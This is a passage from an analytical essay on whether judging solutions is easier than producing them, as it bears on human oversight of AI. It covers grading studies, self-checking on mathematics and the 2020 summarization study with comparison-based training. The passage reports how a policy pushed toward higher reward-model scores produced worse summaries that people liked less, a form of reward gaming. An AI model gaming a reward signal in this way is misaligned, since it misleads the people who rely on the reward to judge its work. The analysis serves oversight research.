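A direct test has people both make and judge solutions to the same tasks. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 American adults solved reasoning problems and graded solutions to such problems. They spent significantly less time grading than solving, which supports the view that judging takes less effort than making. They were also more accurate than most of the AI models tested. But when a solution left out part of the reasoning, their accuracy was close to chance. Grading those solutions was faster than solving but gave almost no signal, so averaging more graders would help very little.

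The AI models had more trouble judging solutions than producing them. They wrote more text when grading solutions with flawed reasoning than when solving the problems themselves, even though the flaws were trivial. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still fail to spot a bad solution to it.

People may not notice when their checking fails. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studied people solving problems with AI help. On one problem, 80.0% said they were confident they could prove their solution correct, but only 47.8% of the solutions were correct. This compares confidence with results, so it cannot show whether the participants would have been better at judging someone else's answer. But it suggests that a reviewer's sense of having checked something is weak evidence that the check worked.

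*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three AI models wrote and judged solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Human experts marked each step of the models' solutions as right or wrong, and each model then checked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

That is a weaker result than it sounds. If a share s of the steps are right, and the model approves a share t of the right steps and catches a share d of the wrong ones, the share it judges correctly is

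s × t + (1 − s) × d

A model that approves every step without reading has t = 1 and d = 0, so its checking score is s, the same as its writing score. A model that gets 30% of its steps right could score 70% by rejecting them all. A checking score above the writing score shows that the model rejects more wrong steps than right ones, which is useful, but it doesn't put the two skills on the same scale. Checking its own work may also have been harder than checking another model's, because a model that misunderstands a step when writing it may misunderstand it again when checking.

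Results on factual questions are mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap between judging and making to the difference between recognition and recall in human memory, where people can often recognise a name they could not recall. But it cites one study that found no such gap in a language model on a set of factual questions, and another that found cases where models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Recognition is easier when the right answer prompts a memory, so it offers no advantage to someone who never knew the fact.

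### Demonstrations against judgments as training data

The 2020 summarization study is the best-known case in which judgments produced better results than demonstrations alone. Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a much larger model trained only on demonstrations. Leike also cites InstructGPT, where about 50,000 comparisons raised people's ratings as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have.

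These results show that comparisons can make a model's output better than the demonstrations it started from. They may not show that judging is easier than making, because different people did the two tasks. Reddit users wrote the human summaries, summing up their own posts for other readers, while the raters were paid, trained and supervised for months. If the raters had written summaries with the same care, the model's summaries might not have been better than theirs.

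The test also didn't compare judgments with demonstrations. The winning model learned from the same Reddit summaries and then from the comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from collecting as many high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore supports adding judgments to demonstrations, but it cannot show which would have improved the model more per hour of work.

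Another concern is that the same kind of rater supplied the training labels and judged the results. A model trained to please these raters should do well with them, even where their taste is poor. For example, raters preferred the models' summaries partly because they were longer. Adjusting for length lowered this preference by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after the adjustment.

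Other tests in the study depended less on raters' taste. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. Part of that ability may have come from the Reddit summaries, because the reward model started as a language model trained to imitate them. The models trained on comparisons also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had only been trained to summarize Reddit posts.

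The raters could also tell when training had gone too far. As the researchers pushed an early model harder towards high reward-model scores, its summaries first improved and then got worse, until a higher score predicted that people would like a summary less. The raters' judgment was still useful after the reward model had stopped predicting it correctly. But raters can catch only the faults they can see, and these summaries were short enough to compare with the original post in a minute or two.

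One small experiment measured making and judging together by having raters make minimal edits to improve a summary and a separate group compare the two versions. The second group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. In the other 15.9% of cases, either the editor had failed to improve the summary or the judge had failed to notice the improvement, and the agreement rate cannot distinguish between these two explanations.
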